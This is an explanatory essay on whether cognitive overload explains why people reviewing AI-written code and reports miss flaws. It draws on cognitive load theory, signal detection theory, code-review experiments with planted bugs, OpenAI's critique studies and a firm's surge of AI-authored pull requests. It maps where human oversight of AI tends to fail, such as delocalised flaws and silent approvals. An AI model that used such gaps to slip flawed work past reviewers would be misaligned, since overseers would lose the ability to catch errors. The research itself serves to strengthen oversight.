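# Cognitive load and missed flaws in human review of AI outputs

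## What cognitive load theory says, and what reviewing AI outputs asks of people

In human review of AI outputs, a person checks what an AI system has produced, such as a code change, a report or a piece of medical advice, before anyone acts on it. Reviewers often miss flaws. One explanation is overload, which occurs when seeing a flaw would require a reviewer to hold more in mind at once than people can. Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s to explain why some teaching fails, gives a detailed account of that limit. If the theory also applies to checking, it should predict which flaws people miss, and an organisation could measure a reviewer's load to decide when to pass a review to someone else. Measuring load would be much less useful if reviewers miss flaws because they check too little despite having capacity to spare, or because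 they check hard but lack the knowledge or evidence that would expose the flaw.

The problem has grown with AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and write faster than people can read. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents raise output while the supply of human attention stays the same, so the queue of unreviewed changes grows as agents get faster, until review becomes "a formality performed under time pressure". The paper proposes having an independent agent review the changes and calling in a human only when the agents flag uncertainty or a change crosses a set level of risk. People would still have to review the cases that are hardest for the agents, so what they can notice still matters.

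European law also relies on people to notice flaws in AI outputs. The AI Act's rules on human oversight, which do not yet apply to high-risk systems, require providers to supply these systems in a form that people can oversee effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers should be able to monitor the system with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and should stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Showing that a given overseer can do this is harder. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle a requirement like effective oversight. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce less specific versions of this requirement.

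AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that help people judge AI outputs that are too long or too hard to judge unaided. For example, the reviewer might be given a critique written by another AI. Any such method is based on an assumption about why unaided reviewers fail.

### Working memory and interacting elements

Working memory holds what a person is thinking about now. It keeps only a few items (the psychologist George Miller put the number at about seven in 1956) and loses them quickly. Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on working memory.

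The limits of working memory apply to new information. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019) make this central to the theory in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*. Once a person has organised knowledge and stored it in long-term memory, it returns to working memory as a single unit, called a schema, however much it contains, and the limits effectively disappear. The classic evidence comes from chess. In the 1940s, Adriaan de Groot found that memory of board positions, and the best moves for each, could account for the skill of strong players. A master therefore has less to think about than a beginner looking at the same board.

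This makes it hard to say how complex a task is, since it depends on who is doing it. The theory measures complexity by element interactivity, the number of pieces of information that a person must hold in mind together because each affects the others. Learning the symbols of the chemical elements is difficult because there are many of them, but interactivity is low because a person can learn that Na stands for sodium without thinking about chlorine. Solving an equation has high interactivity because no step makes sense without the others.

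Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, show how to count the interacting elements in a task. In their example, a student has to solve the equation a/b = c for a. The student multiplies the left side by b, multiplies the right side by b to keep the two sides equal, cancels b on the left, and arrives at a = cb. They count each symbol and each operation along the way as one element, which gives 28 interacting elements for a novice. For an expert who knows the whole procedure, the count is 1.

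The first consequence for review is that a longer output does not always impose more cognitive load. An AI-written code change that renames a variable in four hundred places is tedious to read, but each line can be understood on its own. A ten-line change can be far more demanding if every line depends on the rest.

The counts deserve some suspicion. Chen and colleagues score memorising the area of a parallelogram (base times height) as four interacting elements, yet they score memorising the much longer formula for sin(A+B) as one, because a student can memorise each of its symbols independently. That reasoning seems to apply equally to the parallelogram. For prose, they count 16 or more interacting elements in a paragraph on Kleefstra syndrome, a rare genetic disorder. Several of these, such as "motor difficulties" and "distinctive facial features", look more like items on a list than interacting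 elements. Chen and colleagues describe the measure as an estimate, since nobody can determine exactly what a reader already knows, and they note that most experiments compare only very large differences in interactivity because small ones would probably not show. They also concede that most existing counts are for well-structured subjects like mathematics. Code is fairly close to such subjects, but an AI-written policy report is not, and counting its elements is mostly a matter of judgment.

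### Intrinsic, extraneous and germane load

Intrinsic load depends only on the material and what the person already knows. Extraneous load comes from the presentation of the material, and better presentation would remove it. The two add up, so a clumsy layout does little harm when the content is easy but a lot when the content already fills working memory.

Sweller and his colleagues introduced a third kind in 1998, germane load, meaning the load that learning itself imposes. They assumed that when better teaching removed extraneous load, germane load took its place. The total should then have stayed the same, but numerous experiments found that it fell. Sweller and colleagues therefore redefined germane load in 2019 as the working memory that a person devotes to intrinsic load instead of extraneous load, which adds nothing to the total. For a reviewer, it would be the share of attention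 that goes to the substance of the AI's output rather than to scrolling, searching and working out where things are.

Teaching research describes a split-attention effect, in which people learn less when they have to mentally combine separate pieces of information, such as a diagram and the text beneath it. In the geometry problem that Chen and colleagues analyse, a student with separate text and diagram has to find each angle the text names, which brings the number of elements to eight. Writing each step in the right place on the diagram may reduce that number to as few as two. Reviewers face the same arrangement whenever a claim is on one page and its source is on another.

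The expertise reversal effect occurs when help that benefits novices stops benefiting people who know more, and it can even hinder them. The standard case is the worked example, a problem with its full solution written out. Novices learn more from studying worked examples than from solving the problems themselves. *The influence of the order and congruency* (Wesenberg, Krieglstein and colleagues, 2022) cites an average advantage of a little over half a standard deviation. The advantage shrinks as knowledge grows, and may reverse. If the same is true of review, attaching an explanation to every AI output could help junior reviewers but hinder senior ones.

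### Mental load and mental effort

*Instructional Control of Cognitive Load in the Training of Complex Cognitive Tasks* (Paas and Van Merriënboer, 1994) distinguishes mental load, which is what a task demands, from mental effort, which is the capacity a person actually gives it. A demanding task therefore does not guarantee that a person will work hard at it. The paper illustrates this with two mazes, A and B, of which A is more complex. Maze A carries the higher mental load for everybody, and most people will also put more effort into it. But someone may not take A seriously and try harder at B. People with long practice on A and none on B will also work harder at B.

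Extra effort can also hide an increase in load. A student given a harder problem may try harder and score the same as before, so Paas and Van Merriënboer want researchers to consider effort and performance together. They list rating scales, pupil size and heart-rate variability as ways to measure effort, though each has its own difficulties when used on one person during a single task.

Paas and Van Merriënboer define mental load as a property of the task, the same for everyone, whereas Sweller's intrinsic load depends on what the person knows. A reviewer's low effort may therefore have at least three sources: an easy output, a reviewer who knows the subject well, or a reviewer who has decided not to try. An organisation would want to escalate the item (send it to a second reviewer or a slower process) only in the last case, but it cannot distinguish the three from the effort reading alone.

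### From learning to finding faults

Sweller developed cognitive load theory to explain learning, and that is what researchers have tested it on. In the usual experiment, they teach two groups in different ways and compare their scores on a later test. Many of the founding experiments did not try to compare load directly. As Sweller and colleagues acknowledge, researchers used the theory to design a teaching method and, if students then learned more, took the result as support for the theory. Applying the theory to error detection extends it beyond learning, and its success in classrooms does not by itself show that the extension holds.

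Reviewing differs from learning in ways that could matter. A student has to retain something in long-term memory, whereas a reviewer who finds the flaw has done the job even if they forget everything an hour later. A reviewer can also take notes, run the code or come back the next day, all of which reduce the load on working memory.

Worked examples show the difference most clearly, because an AI output is a kind of worked example in which someone else has done the work and the reader studies the result. Chen and colleagues explain that worked examples are easy on novices because the solution is already there, so the reader can attend to a few elements at a time and ignore the rest. This helps someone learn algebra from a correct solution, but it also means that a person checking an output can read all of it comfortably without ever comparing the two parts that contradict each other. According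 to Wesenberg and colleagues, Sweller and his co-authors noted in 1998 that students given only worked examples may process them superficially, since nothing requires them to take part.

In this literature, the studies closest to reviewing AI outputs are those that deliberately put mistakes into worked examples. *The Role of Worked Examples in Supporting Early Math Learning* gives the simplest case, a multi-digit subtraction in which the imaginary solver forgot to carry a one. The pupil has to track every step to find the mistake.

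In *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples*, Beege, Schneider and colleagues (2021) divided 128 students into four groups, whose examples of computer code contained syntactic errors (the code breaks the rules of the language), semantic errors (the code is well formed but its logic is wrong), both or neither. The students found and corrected the syntactic errors fairly accurately, and those who did so reported lower mental load and learned more. They rarely detected the semantic errors, and including these errors made no difference to mental load.

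That null result is the study's most useful finding for measuring load. A flaw that the reader does not notice seems to add nothing to the reader's load, so the measurement is the same whether the code is sound or contains an error the student missed. The study is a limited guide to professional review because its participants were novices and its purpose was teaching. Beege and colleagues attribute the misses to the semantic errors being too difficult for beginners to detect and fix. This fits the overload and missing-knowledge explanations equally well. In cognitive load theory the two overlap, because a person without the right schemas has more separate elements to hold in working memory. They differ only where the reviewer lacks a particular fact that spare working memory could not supply, such as how a tax rule changed last month.

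People also look for errors in different ways. In *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts*, students thought aloud while they searched written solutions for faulty reasoning. Most of the high-ability students read the question and tried to write their own solution. Most of the average students went straight to the given solution and were easily swayed by it. The better strategy takes more effort, so the students working hardest may well have caught more errors, contrary to a simple rule that high load means missed flaws. But ability and strategy went together, so the study doesn't show how the average students would have done if they had been made to solve the problem first.

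Most other studies of flawed examples test whether the mistakes help people learn, and they do help a little. Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025), in *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*, pooled 42 papers and found an average gain of 0.136 standard deviations over correct examples or ordinary problem-solving. The gain was larger when students received an explanation of the error or a prompt to explain it themselves. Stark, Kopp and Fischer saw the same pattern among 153 medical students, who gained diagnostic knowledge mainly when flawed cases came with detailed feedback. *Wrong answers, right learning*, teaching advice from the University of Maine at Presque Isle, gives an example of such a prompt: "Why is this step wrong?" Reviewers don't get that question, which reveals both that there is an error and where it is.

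Evidence is mixed on whether the benefit of flawed examples depends on prior knowledge. Wesenberg and colleagues list studies in which flawed examples suited students who knew more and correct ones suited students who knew little, one study with roughly the opposite result, and several that found no difference. In their own experiment, 83 university students learned a set of arithmetic shortcuts from one correct and one flawed example, in either order. The order did not change how much they learned overall. Seeing the correct example first was associated with lower mental load, which was associated with better learning. Students who saw the flawed example first judged more accurately how well they had done. If the same is true of reviewers, some exposure to known errors might correct their overconfidence without making them better at reviewing.

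### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Learning studies report test scores, but review needs a different measure. The share of flaws caught is the obvious choice, though it misleads on its own because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every flaw. Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on how people pick faint signals out of noise, addresses this problem by sorting judgments into four categories.

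| | Reviewer objects | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Output has a flaw** | Hit | Miss |
| **Output is sound** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

Research on automation also distinguishes omission errors from commission errors. An omission error is missing a problem that the machine did not flag, as when a reviewer overlooks a fault because an AI checker did not report it. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the machine, as when a reviewer approves an AI's faulty code. The table counts both examples as misses.

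From the rates of hits and false alarms one can work out two separate things about a reviewer. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells flawed outputs from sound ones. The criterion is how much suspicion the reviewer needs before objecting. In symbols, with *z* standing for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

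A larger *d′* means better discrimination, and a more negative *c* means a readier objector.

Suppose Ana and Ben each review 100 flawed and 100 sound outputs. Ana objects to 60 of the flawed outputs and 10 of the sound ones, while Ben objects to 90 of the flawed and 40 of the sound. Both are right about 150 of the 200 outputs, and both have a *d′* of about 1.53. Ben misses a quarter as many flaws as Ana only because his criterion is lower (−0.51, compared with her +0.51). A third reviewer, Carla, who caught 90 flaws with only 10 false alarms would have a *d′* of 2.56 and would be better than either of them at telling flawed outputs from sound ones.

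Suspicion makes reviewers send back more good changes in a working queue, because most outputs there are sound. With 50 flawed changes among 1,000, Ana lets 20 flaws through and sends back 95 good changes, while Ben, who is more suspicious, lets 5 flaws through and sends back 380 good changes.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying signal detection theory to the oversight of AI. They consider reliable error detection crucial to effective oversight, and the theory lets researchers ask which features of the task, the system and the person affect sensitivity and which affect the criterion. They extend it from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, provided someone first chooses a standard of fairness. Other kinds of flaws need a standard too, because nobody can score a hit or a miss without knowing whether the output had a flaw,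 and two competent people may disagree about whether an AI-written strategy memo has one.

Separating the two quantities is useful in practice because they call for different fixes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which treats AI models as the overseers, points out that a judge's accuracy can change because the judge sees the difference better or because it has become more suspicious, and that a single accuracy score cannot show which. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) studies human analysts and traces a change of criterion to the design of the AI. When a system recommends an answer, its agreement with the analyst changes how much evidence the analyst thinks is enough. Systems that help the analyst weigh hypotheses leave that threshold about where it would be without AI.

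In theory, an overloaded reviewer loses sensitivity because they cannot bring the relevant information together, while a reviewer who trusts the AI and readily approves its outputs requires more evidence before objecting. In practice, the two effects will be harder to separate, because a reviewer who hardly looks at an output also loses sensitivity.

### One code change, two flaws

An online shop wants to give a single 10% discount on orders of ten or more items. An AI agent writes a change to three files. The pricing file works out the price of an order, the checkout file passes that price along, and the invoice file produces the amount to charge.

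In one version of the change, the flaw sits inside a single function in the pricing file. The code tests whether `quantity > 10`, so a customer who orders exactly ten items pays full price. To see this, a novice must hold nine elements in mind at once: (1) the number ten in the shop's rule, (2) the words "or more", (3) the variable `quantity`, (4) the sign `>`, (5) the 10 in the code, (6) an order of exactly ten, (7) the false result of the test for that order, (8) the full price that the function then returns and (9) the reduced price that the rule calls for. An experienced programmer holds only two elements, "ten or more" and "more than ten", and sees that they do not match.

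In the other version, the pricing function correctly takes 10% off orders of ten or more items. The checkout file passes this reduced price to the invoice file, which takes 10% off whatever price it receives. Ten items at $10 each should cost $90, but the customer pays $81. Each file looks sensible by itself, and the invoice would have been right if the checkout file had passed the full price, so a reviewer has to compare all three to find the flaw. This is a delocalised flaw, meaning one that is visible only when someone compares separate parts of an output.

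The novice's count now comes to 20 elements. The pricing file contributes seven: the three parts of its test, the three parts of its multiplication, and the fact that the price it returns already includes the discount. The checkout file contributes four: the call to the pricing function, the name it gives the result, the call that passes the result on, and the realisation that this is the reduced price. The invoice file contributes another seven: the incoming price under a new name, a three-part test, and a three-part multiplication. The last two elements are the rule that the discount applies once and the fact that it has applied twice. An expert needs four elements: pricing returns a reduced price, checkout passes it on, invoice reduces the price it receives, and the rule allows one reduction.

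Someone else could split or merge these elements and get different totals, for the same reasons that Chen and colleagues' counts are disputable, but the pattern depends less on the exact counts. By Miller's rough figure of seven, both flaws overload the novice and neither overloads the expert. The expert's count also rises only from two to four, a difference that would be hard to detect in an experiment. So if experienced programmers miss delocalised flaws much more often than local ones, the intrinsic load of the comparison is unlikely to be the full reason.

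Extraneous load could account for some of the rest. The four elements that matter are in different files, and a real change may have forty files. The reviewer has to follow calls from one file to the next, remember how to get back, and abandon the calls that turn out to be irrelevant, much like the geometry student searching for angles. A tool that showed the three relevant lines side by side would remove nearly all of this load, but choosing those lines is most of the work of finding the flaw. Expertise also helps less here than in algebra. A senior engineer has schemas for the programming language and for common mistakes, but nobody has a schema for how the parts of this program fit together if an agent wrote them an hour ago.

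The counts also apply only to a reviewer who finds the flaw. Someone who opens the three files in turn, finds each one reasonable and clicks "approve" misses the flaw, and the customer still pays $81. That reviewer never held even four elements in mind, let alone twenty, so their working memory was under little strain throughout.

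## The view that reviewers miss flaws because they are overloaded

The reviewer who approved the $81 charge without straining their working memory seems to contradict the view that overload causes missed flaws, but a defender of the view has a good reply. People who try to trace a price across many files lose their place, and after a few attempts they settle for reading one file at a time, which is comfortable but finds only the flaws within a single file. On this account, the reviewer's load was low because they had already given up on a comparison that overloaded them.

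AI agents make this view more plausible, because even a senior engineer has no schema for how newly generated code fits together. Trying harder does not enlarge working memory. If this view is right, telling reviewers to be careful will achieve little, and organisations should instead reduce how much each reviewer has to hold in mind.

With this reply, the view can explain misses under high load as overload and misses under low load as giving up in the face of overload, so no measurement of load could count against it. To make the view testable, its proponents have to predict which flaws people will miss and which people will miss them.

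### Four predictions

Cognitive load theory supports at least four predictions about review:

1. Reviewers will miss delocalised flaws more often than local ones, since they have to hold the separate parts in mind together.
2. Misses will rise with the number of interacting elements, and length alone will matter much less.
3. Poor layout will add misses, especially when the content is already demanding.
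4. Novices will miss more than experts, with the widest gap on flaws that involve many interacting elements.

The rival explanations predict many of the same results. Comparing files takes time, so a reviewer who checks too little will also miss more delocalised flaws, and a bad layout gives that reviewer another reason to stop early. Novices know less, so they would do worse even with unlimited working memory. Measuring reviewers' working memory would be a sharper test. If overload causes the misses, people with more capacity should catch more of the flaws that require comparison but have little advantage on the rest.

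### Working memory and planted bugs

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, ran that test on 50 people, 46 of them professional developers. Everyone reviewed one small and two large changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor that none of them had worked on, and took as long as they wanted. The researchers planted extra bugs in the changes, bringing the total to 22, and classed six of these as delocalised. One was a call that passed its two arguments in the wrong order, which a reviewer could spot only by comparing the call with a definition elsewhere in the change.

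After the reviews, 45 of the participants took an operation span test of working memory. The screen alternates between letters and arithmetic problems, and after three to seven letters the participant has to recall them. Because the arithmetic interrupts rehearsal, the score (out of 50) reflects how much someone can store while thinking about something else.

People with higher memory scores found more delocalised bugs. The correlation was 0.24 for delocalised bugs and −0.01 for local ones, measured by Kendall's tau, where 0 means that two rankings are unrelated and 1 means that they match perfectly. The overload view predicts this contrast. It is harder to explain by carelessness or ignorance, because a careless or ignorant reviewer should miss both kinds of bug, whatever their memory.

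The association is modest, however, and review time was more strongly associated with finding bugs (0.44 for delocalised bugs). The researchers' statistical model predicted that a reviewer would find one more of the six delocalised bugs with a memory score about 12 points higher, or with about 47 more minutes of reviewing. Some reviewers with high memory scores found few of these bugs, so a good memory seems helpful but not sufficient.

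Whether reviewers missed delocalised bugs more often is a separate matter. The averages that Baum and colleagues report for each change give these detection rates:

| Change | Lines shown | Complexity | Local bugs found | Delocalised bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 12 | 50% | 76% |
| Large A | 490 | 57 | 35% | 35% |
| Large B | 233 | 83 | 41% | 21% |

Over all three changes, reviewers found 40% of the local bugs and 35% of the delocalised ones. The difference is slight, and in the small change they found a larger share of the delocalised bugs. The researchers did not match the two kinds of bug for difficulty, so the comparison can't refute the prediction, but it offers little support for it.

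The table also provides evidence about the effect of length. Change A was twice as long as change B but less complex, and reviewers found 35% of all the bugs in each. Complexity here is the number of independent routes through the code, at best a rough stand-in for interacting elements. Reviewers did worse on delocalised bugs in change B than in change A and slightly better on local ones, as the overload view would suggest, although the comparison includes only five delocalised bugs.

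The swapped arguments allow a cleaner comparison, because the same kind of mistake appeared in both the small change and change A. Reviewers caught it in 38 of 50 small reviews. Among the 25 people who had change A as their first large review, only nine caught one of the swaps there. The flaw has about the same number of elements in both places (a call, a definition and the order of the arguments in each), so something about the larger change made people miss it more often.

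Extraneous load could explain why reviewers did worse on the larger change, since they had to search through 15 parts instead of three. If so, people with less working memory should have suffered more from the larger change, but Baum and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind. They could not tell whether reviewers were overloaded or had decided to put in less effort than the change needed.

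### Reordering the code

The same experiment also tested the order in which reviewers see the parts of a change. Baum and colleagues had a theory about the best order, which was mostly to put related parts next to each other. They showed each participant one of the two large changes in a better order, according to the theory, and the other in a worse order, and measured how many bugs people found per hour.

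The results were inconclusive. None of the differences was statistically significant, and only 50 participants finished, though the researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60. When both orders kept the parts of each file together, the 18 participants found a median of 8.7 bugs an hour with the better order and 5.5 with the worse one. When the orders could mix parts of different files, the median was again higher with the better order (9.4 against 7.0), but the mean was slightly higher with the worse one.

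If layout matters because it uses up working memory, people with lower memory scores should benefit most from a better order. The first comparison gives this overload view some tentative support. Among the 11 people with below-median memory scores, the better order nearly doubled the median, from 5.3 to 10.1 bugs found an hour. But a subgroup of 11 is too small to establish the effect, which would need to be tested in a larger experiment.

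Participants did notice the difference in ordering. When asked which large change was more complicated, 26 chose the badly ordered one and 13 chose the well-ordered one. But good ordering may make a change easier to read without helping reviewers find more bugs.

### Experience

Forty of the 50 participants had at least three years of professional experience, so the experiment is a weak test of the prediction about novices. Years of experience correlated about equally with finding delocalised bugs (0.24) and local ones (0.21). How often people reviewed code correlated more strongly with finding delocalised bugs (0.31) than local ones (0.13). Frequent reviewers may have learned to treat a call and its definition as one unit, as the theory suggests, or simply learned that looking at both is useful.

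*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed studies of people who work with automated systems and found complacency, meaning poor monitoring of the machine, in both novices and experts, which is a reason not to expect too much of experts. The complacency appeared when other tasks competed with the automated one for attention. This fits the overload view only loosely, because a person can have too much to do without any single task exceeding working memory.

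### Outputs that are hard to verify

Human factors researchers had generally held that automation bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in their systematic review *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found it in single tasks too, typically when people were diagnosing a problem instead of monitoring a system, and when the machine's output was complex to verify. They concluded that the bias appears to be associated with the cognitive load people experience, and suggested reducing that load to prevent it.

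If that is right, it applies to AI outputs better than most control-room research does, because a reviewer reading one AI-written report is doing a single task that is hard to verify. But the evidence was thin. Lyell and Coiera describe a fragmented literature in which studies reported automation bias in very different ways and few tested it statistically against a control condition. Without a comparison to people doing the same task unaided, researchers can't tell whether the machine's bad advice caused an error or the person would have made it anyway.

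Linking verification complexity to load is also an inference. An output that is complex to verify takes longer to check and often requires more knowledge, so reviewers might accept it because they lack time or knowledge. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which researchers varied task complexity directly and found no effect on these errors.

### Summaries, splitting and critiques

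Scalable oversight methods offer a more practical test, and cognitive load theory suggests why each might help and where it might fail.

Summaries replace many elements with a few. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives the example of judging a summary of a whole book, which is much easier with summaries of the chapters. But a summary can leave out the flaw. "Applies a 10% discount to orders of ten or more" is a fair summary of the shop's code change, but it would wrongly reassure a reviewer because it doesn't mention the flaw.

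Splitting a review among several people gives each person a piece small enough to handle. This suits long outputs whose parts are independent, but it can make delocalised flaws, which span several parts, harder to find. If three people each review one of the shop's files, each has an easy job and approves the file. Somebody still has to check how the files fit together, which means dealing with the interacting elements that made the original review hard.

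To write a critique, a model reads the output and describes possible flaws. This approach assumes that checking a criticism is easier than coming up with it. A critique of the shop's change might point out that the invoice file discounts a price that already includes the discount. The reviewer would then need to hold only a few elements in mind and would know which lines to read.

### OpenAI's critique experiments

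Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested critiques on summaries that answered a question about a text, such as what a story's setting was. Some summaries came from a model, some from people writing honestly, and some from people asked to include a flaw that would be hard to detect. For each summary, one labeller (a person paid to evaluate outputs) searched for flaws unaided, and another saw eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt with a click and edit.

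Labellers who saw critiques reported about 50% more flaws. On the deliberately misleading summaries, they found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unaided labellers. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted labellers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unaided labellers' criticisms, so the improvement did not come from accepting every suggestion.

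However, the task was fairly easy. OpenAI acknowledged that people understand summarisation well and need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, yet unaided labellers missed the planted flaw nearly three-quarters of the time. The instructions may have contributed, since they told labellers to read only as much of the text as they needed to write their criticisms.

Two years later, OpenAI turned to code review. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques. To get code with known flaws, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into Python that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code. They could run it and consult manuals, and they spent about 50 minutes on each example.

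CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more comprehensive reviews than reviewers working alone. They also reported more imaginary bugs than those working alone, but fewer than CriticGPT did by itself.

McAleese and colleagues read the human reviews to see why people had done worse. They attributed most of the difference, in order, to shorter reviews, unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries, and bugs that were hard to spot. Overload fits best with the last cause. The ranking is the researchers' own impression, and their experiment left out the cases where overload should matter most, because the code was short and never spanned several files, and they did not investigate bugs spread across many lines.

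### Lower load or a pointer to the flaw

These gains may have little to do with load, because a critique also shows the reviewer where the flaw is. If critiques free up working memory, reviewers should get better at finding flaws that the AI has missed. Reviewers will catch little beyond what the AI catches if critiques only show them where to look.

In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, assistance seems to have helped more by pointing out flaws than by easing the labellers' load. Assisted labellers took most of their criticisms from the model and edited only 15% of those. The number they took was about equal to the number that unaided labellers found in total. Since assisted labellers reported about 50% more criticisms, they must have written roughly half as many of their own as unaided labellers did. This is only suggestive, because the model had already listed some of the flaws they would have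 found themselves. Assistance also did not save them time.

In the CriticGPT experiment, reviewers often deleted the model's comments and less often added new ones. Their reviews were no more comprehensive than the model's alone, so they helped mainly by removing false claims.

Another test by McAleese and colleagues suggests that reviewers catch more flaws when a critique points to them. They ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that one person had already rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a reviewer who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second person rated supposedly flawless answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The 24% figure covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, so the two groups are not strictly comparable.

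Separating the two effects would take at least three groups of reviewers. One would work unaided, one would see the AI's critique, and one would see the relevant passages side by side with no hint that anything was wrong. Baum and colleagues' reordering is closest to the third condition, but its effect on detection was uncertain.

OpenAI's models were far weaker than current ones, and newer human trials have not settled the question. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they rated their cognitive burden lower and their confidence higher, even when its help led them to change a correct answer to a wrong one or when they kept a wrong answer. In about a third of cases, their confidence rose without justification. A tool can therefore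 make a task feel easier without making people better at spotting errors.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how AAAI-26, a large AI conference, supplied AI-written reviews of submitted papers alongside human ones. Survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine measures of quality, but 49% agreed that the AI had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. The survey collected opinions about the reviews and did not test whether anyone found more flaws.

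*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned pilot that is better controlled. Fifty students will first write a review unaided. Some will then receive AI feedback while the others keep working alone for the same amount of time. This will separate the effect of feedback from the effect of extra time, but it will not show whether feedback helps by lowering cognitive load.

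### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month to 44. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

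Pull requests at this company tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer faced about twice as many, and the changes also got longer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, still fell slightly, even though the company should have accepted more bad code if overloaded reviewers miss more flaws.

This is weak evidence against the overload view, because reverts are a poor measure of missed flaws. A missed flaw leads to a revert only if somebody notices the problem, traces it to the right change and undoes that change instead of repairing it. The shop's double discount might go unnoticed for a while, since few customers complain about paying $81 instead of $90. Once the accounts department noticed, an engineer would probably write a one-line fix rather than revert the original change, because other code would by then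 depend on it.

A flat revert rate could hide a large rise in missed flaws. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes are flawed, and reviewers who used to catch 40 of them now catch 20. The number of missed flaws has tripled, from 10 to 30. If one in ten of those leads to a revert, reverts rise from one to three per 1,000 changes. Companies also revert changes for reasons unrelated to bugs, such as a feature launched too early, and a small shift in the number of those reverts would mask the increase.

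The company's figures are compatible with something like this. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, more than pull requests overall, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. They found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature, but this check was coarse because they could not see which files each change touched. They read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they cannot rule out hidden harms.

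Reverts could also have stayed flat because fewer flaws reached human reviewers, or because something else caught them. The models improved during the study, so the code may have contained fewer flaws. The company also expanded AI review from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

The changes in human review are better evidence of how people coped. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers are unlikely to have read twice as much code with the same care, although an approval without comment can follow a careful reading.

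He and colleagues describe this as a doubling of "load per reviewer", meaning the number of pull requests per reviewer. This is different from cognitive load, because a person who reviews 20 changes in a day does not have to hold all 20 in mind at once. A long queue can tire people, but it can also lead them to ration their attention, and the rise in silent approvals fits rationing at least as well as overload.

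### Reports from reviewers

Open-source projects show a similar decline in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed pull requests from 224 organisations that work on AI. A human other than the author reviewed about 80% of those with no sign of AI authorship, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated that gap. The rate was much lower for "fleet operators", falling from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Flaws in changes that no second person formally reviewed could be missed without any reviewer being overloaded.

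Some people who review AI outputs complain of overload. *Human Oversight and Overload* (Garousi, 2026) collects accounts from software developers, one of whom wrote that "every AI suggestion must be read with suspicion until proven correct". Engineers in Garousi's own field study said that when they asked for a moderately complex feature, they got long outputs with alternative versions and optional extras, which they had to compare against the rest of their system. That sounds like high element interactivity. But seven of the collection's eight sources are blog posts and similar writing by practitioners, and only two of the eight discuss cognitive overload. These accounts show that some developers feel overwhelmed, but not how common this is or whether it makes them miss flaws.

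Tate and Yang, in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, make a similar case about experts who review AI-written reports, drawing on an industry panel they held in 2026. Someone with little knowledge of a subject can use AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert then spends hours correcting it. Tate and Yang estimate that reviewers used to do about 20% of the work on such a document and now do more than 80%. They write that reviewers sometimes have to "let it go" because they cannot cope with the volume.

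An overworked expert who approves a report without checking it further has also decided to stop, and may know quite well where the errors are likely to be. Tate and Yang worry that burnt-out experts will resign and that their junior replacements will trust AI-written content more and approve it faster. Those replacements would miss more flaws than the experts did, even though they would probably find the job less demanding.

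## The view that reviewers miss flaws because they check too little

People who hold this view think the trusting junior reviewers whom Tate and Yang worry about are typical. Most outputs from a good AI system are sound, checking each one takes time, and a reviewer who has skipped forty checks without consequence has little reason to do the next one. Reviewers therefore check less, which lowers their cognitive load and lets more flaws through.

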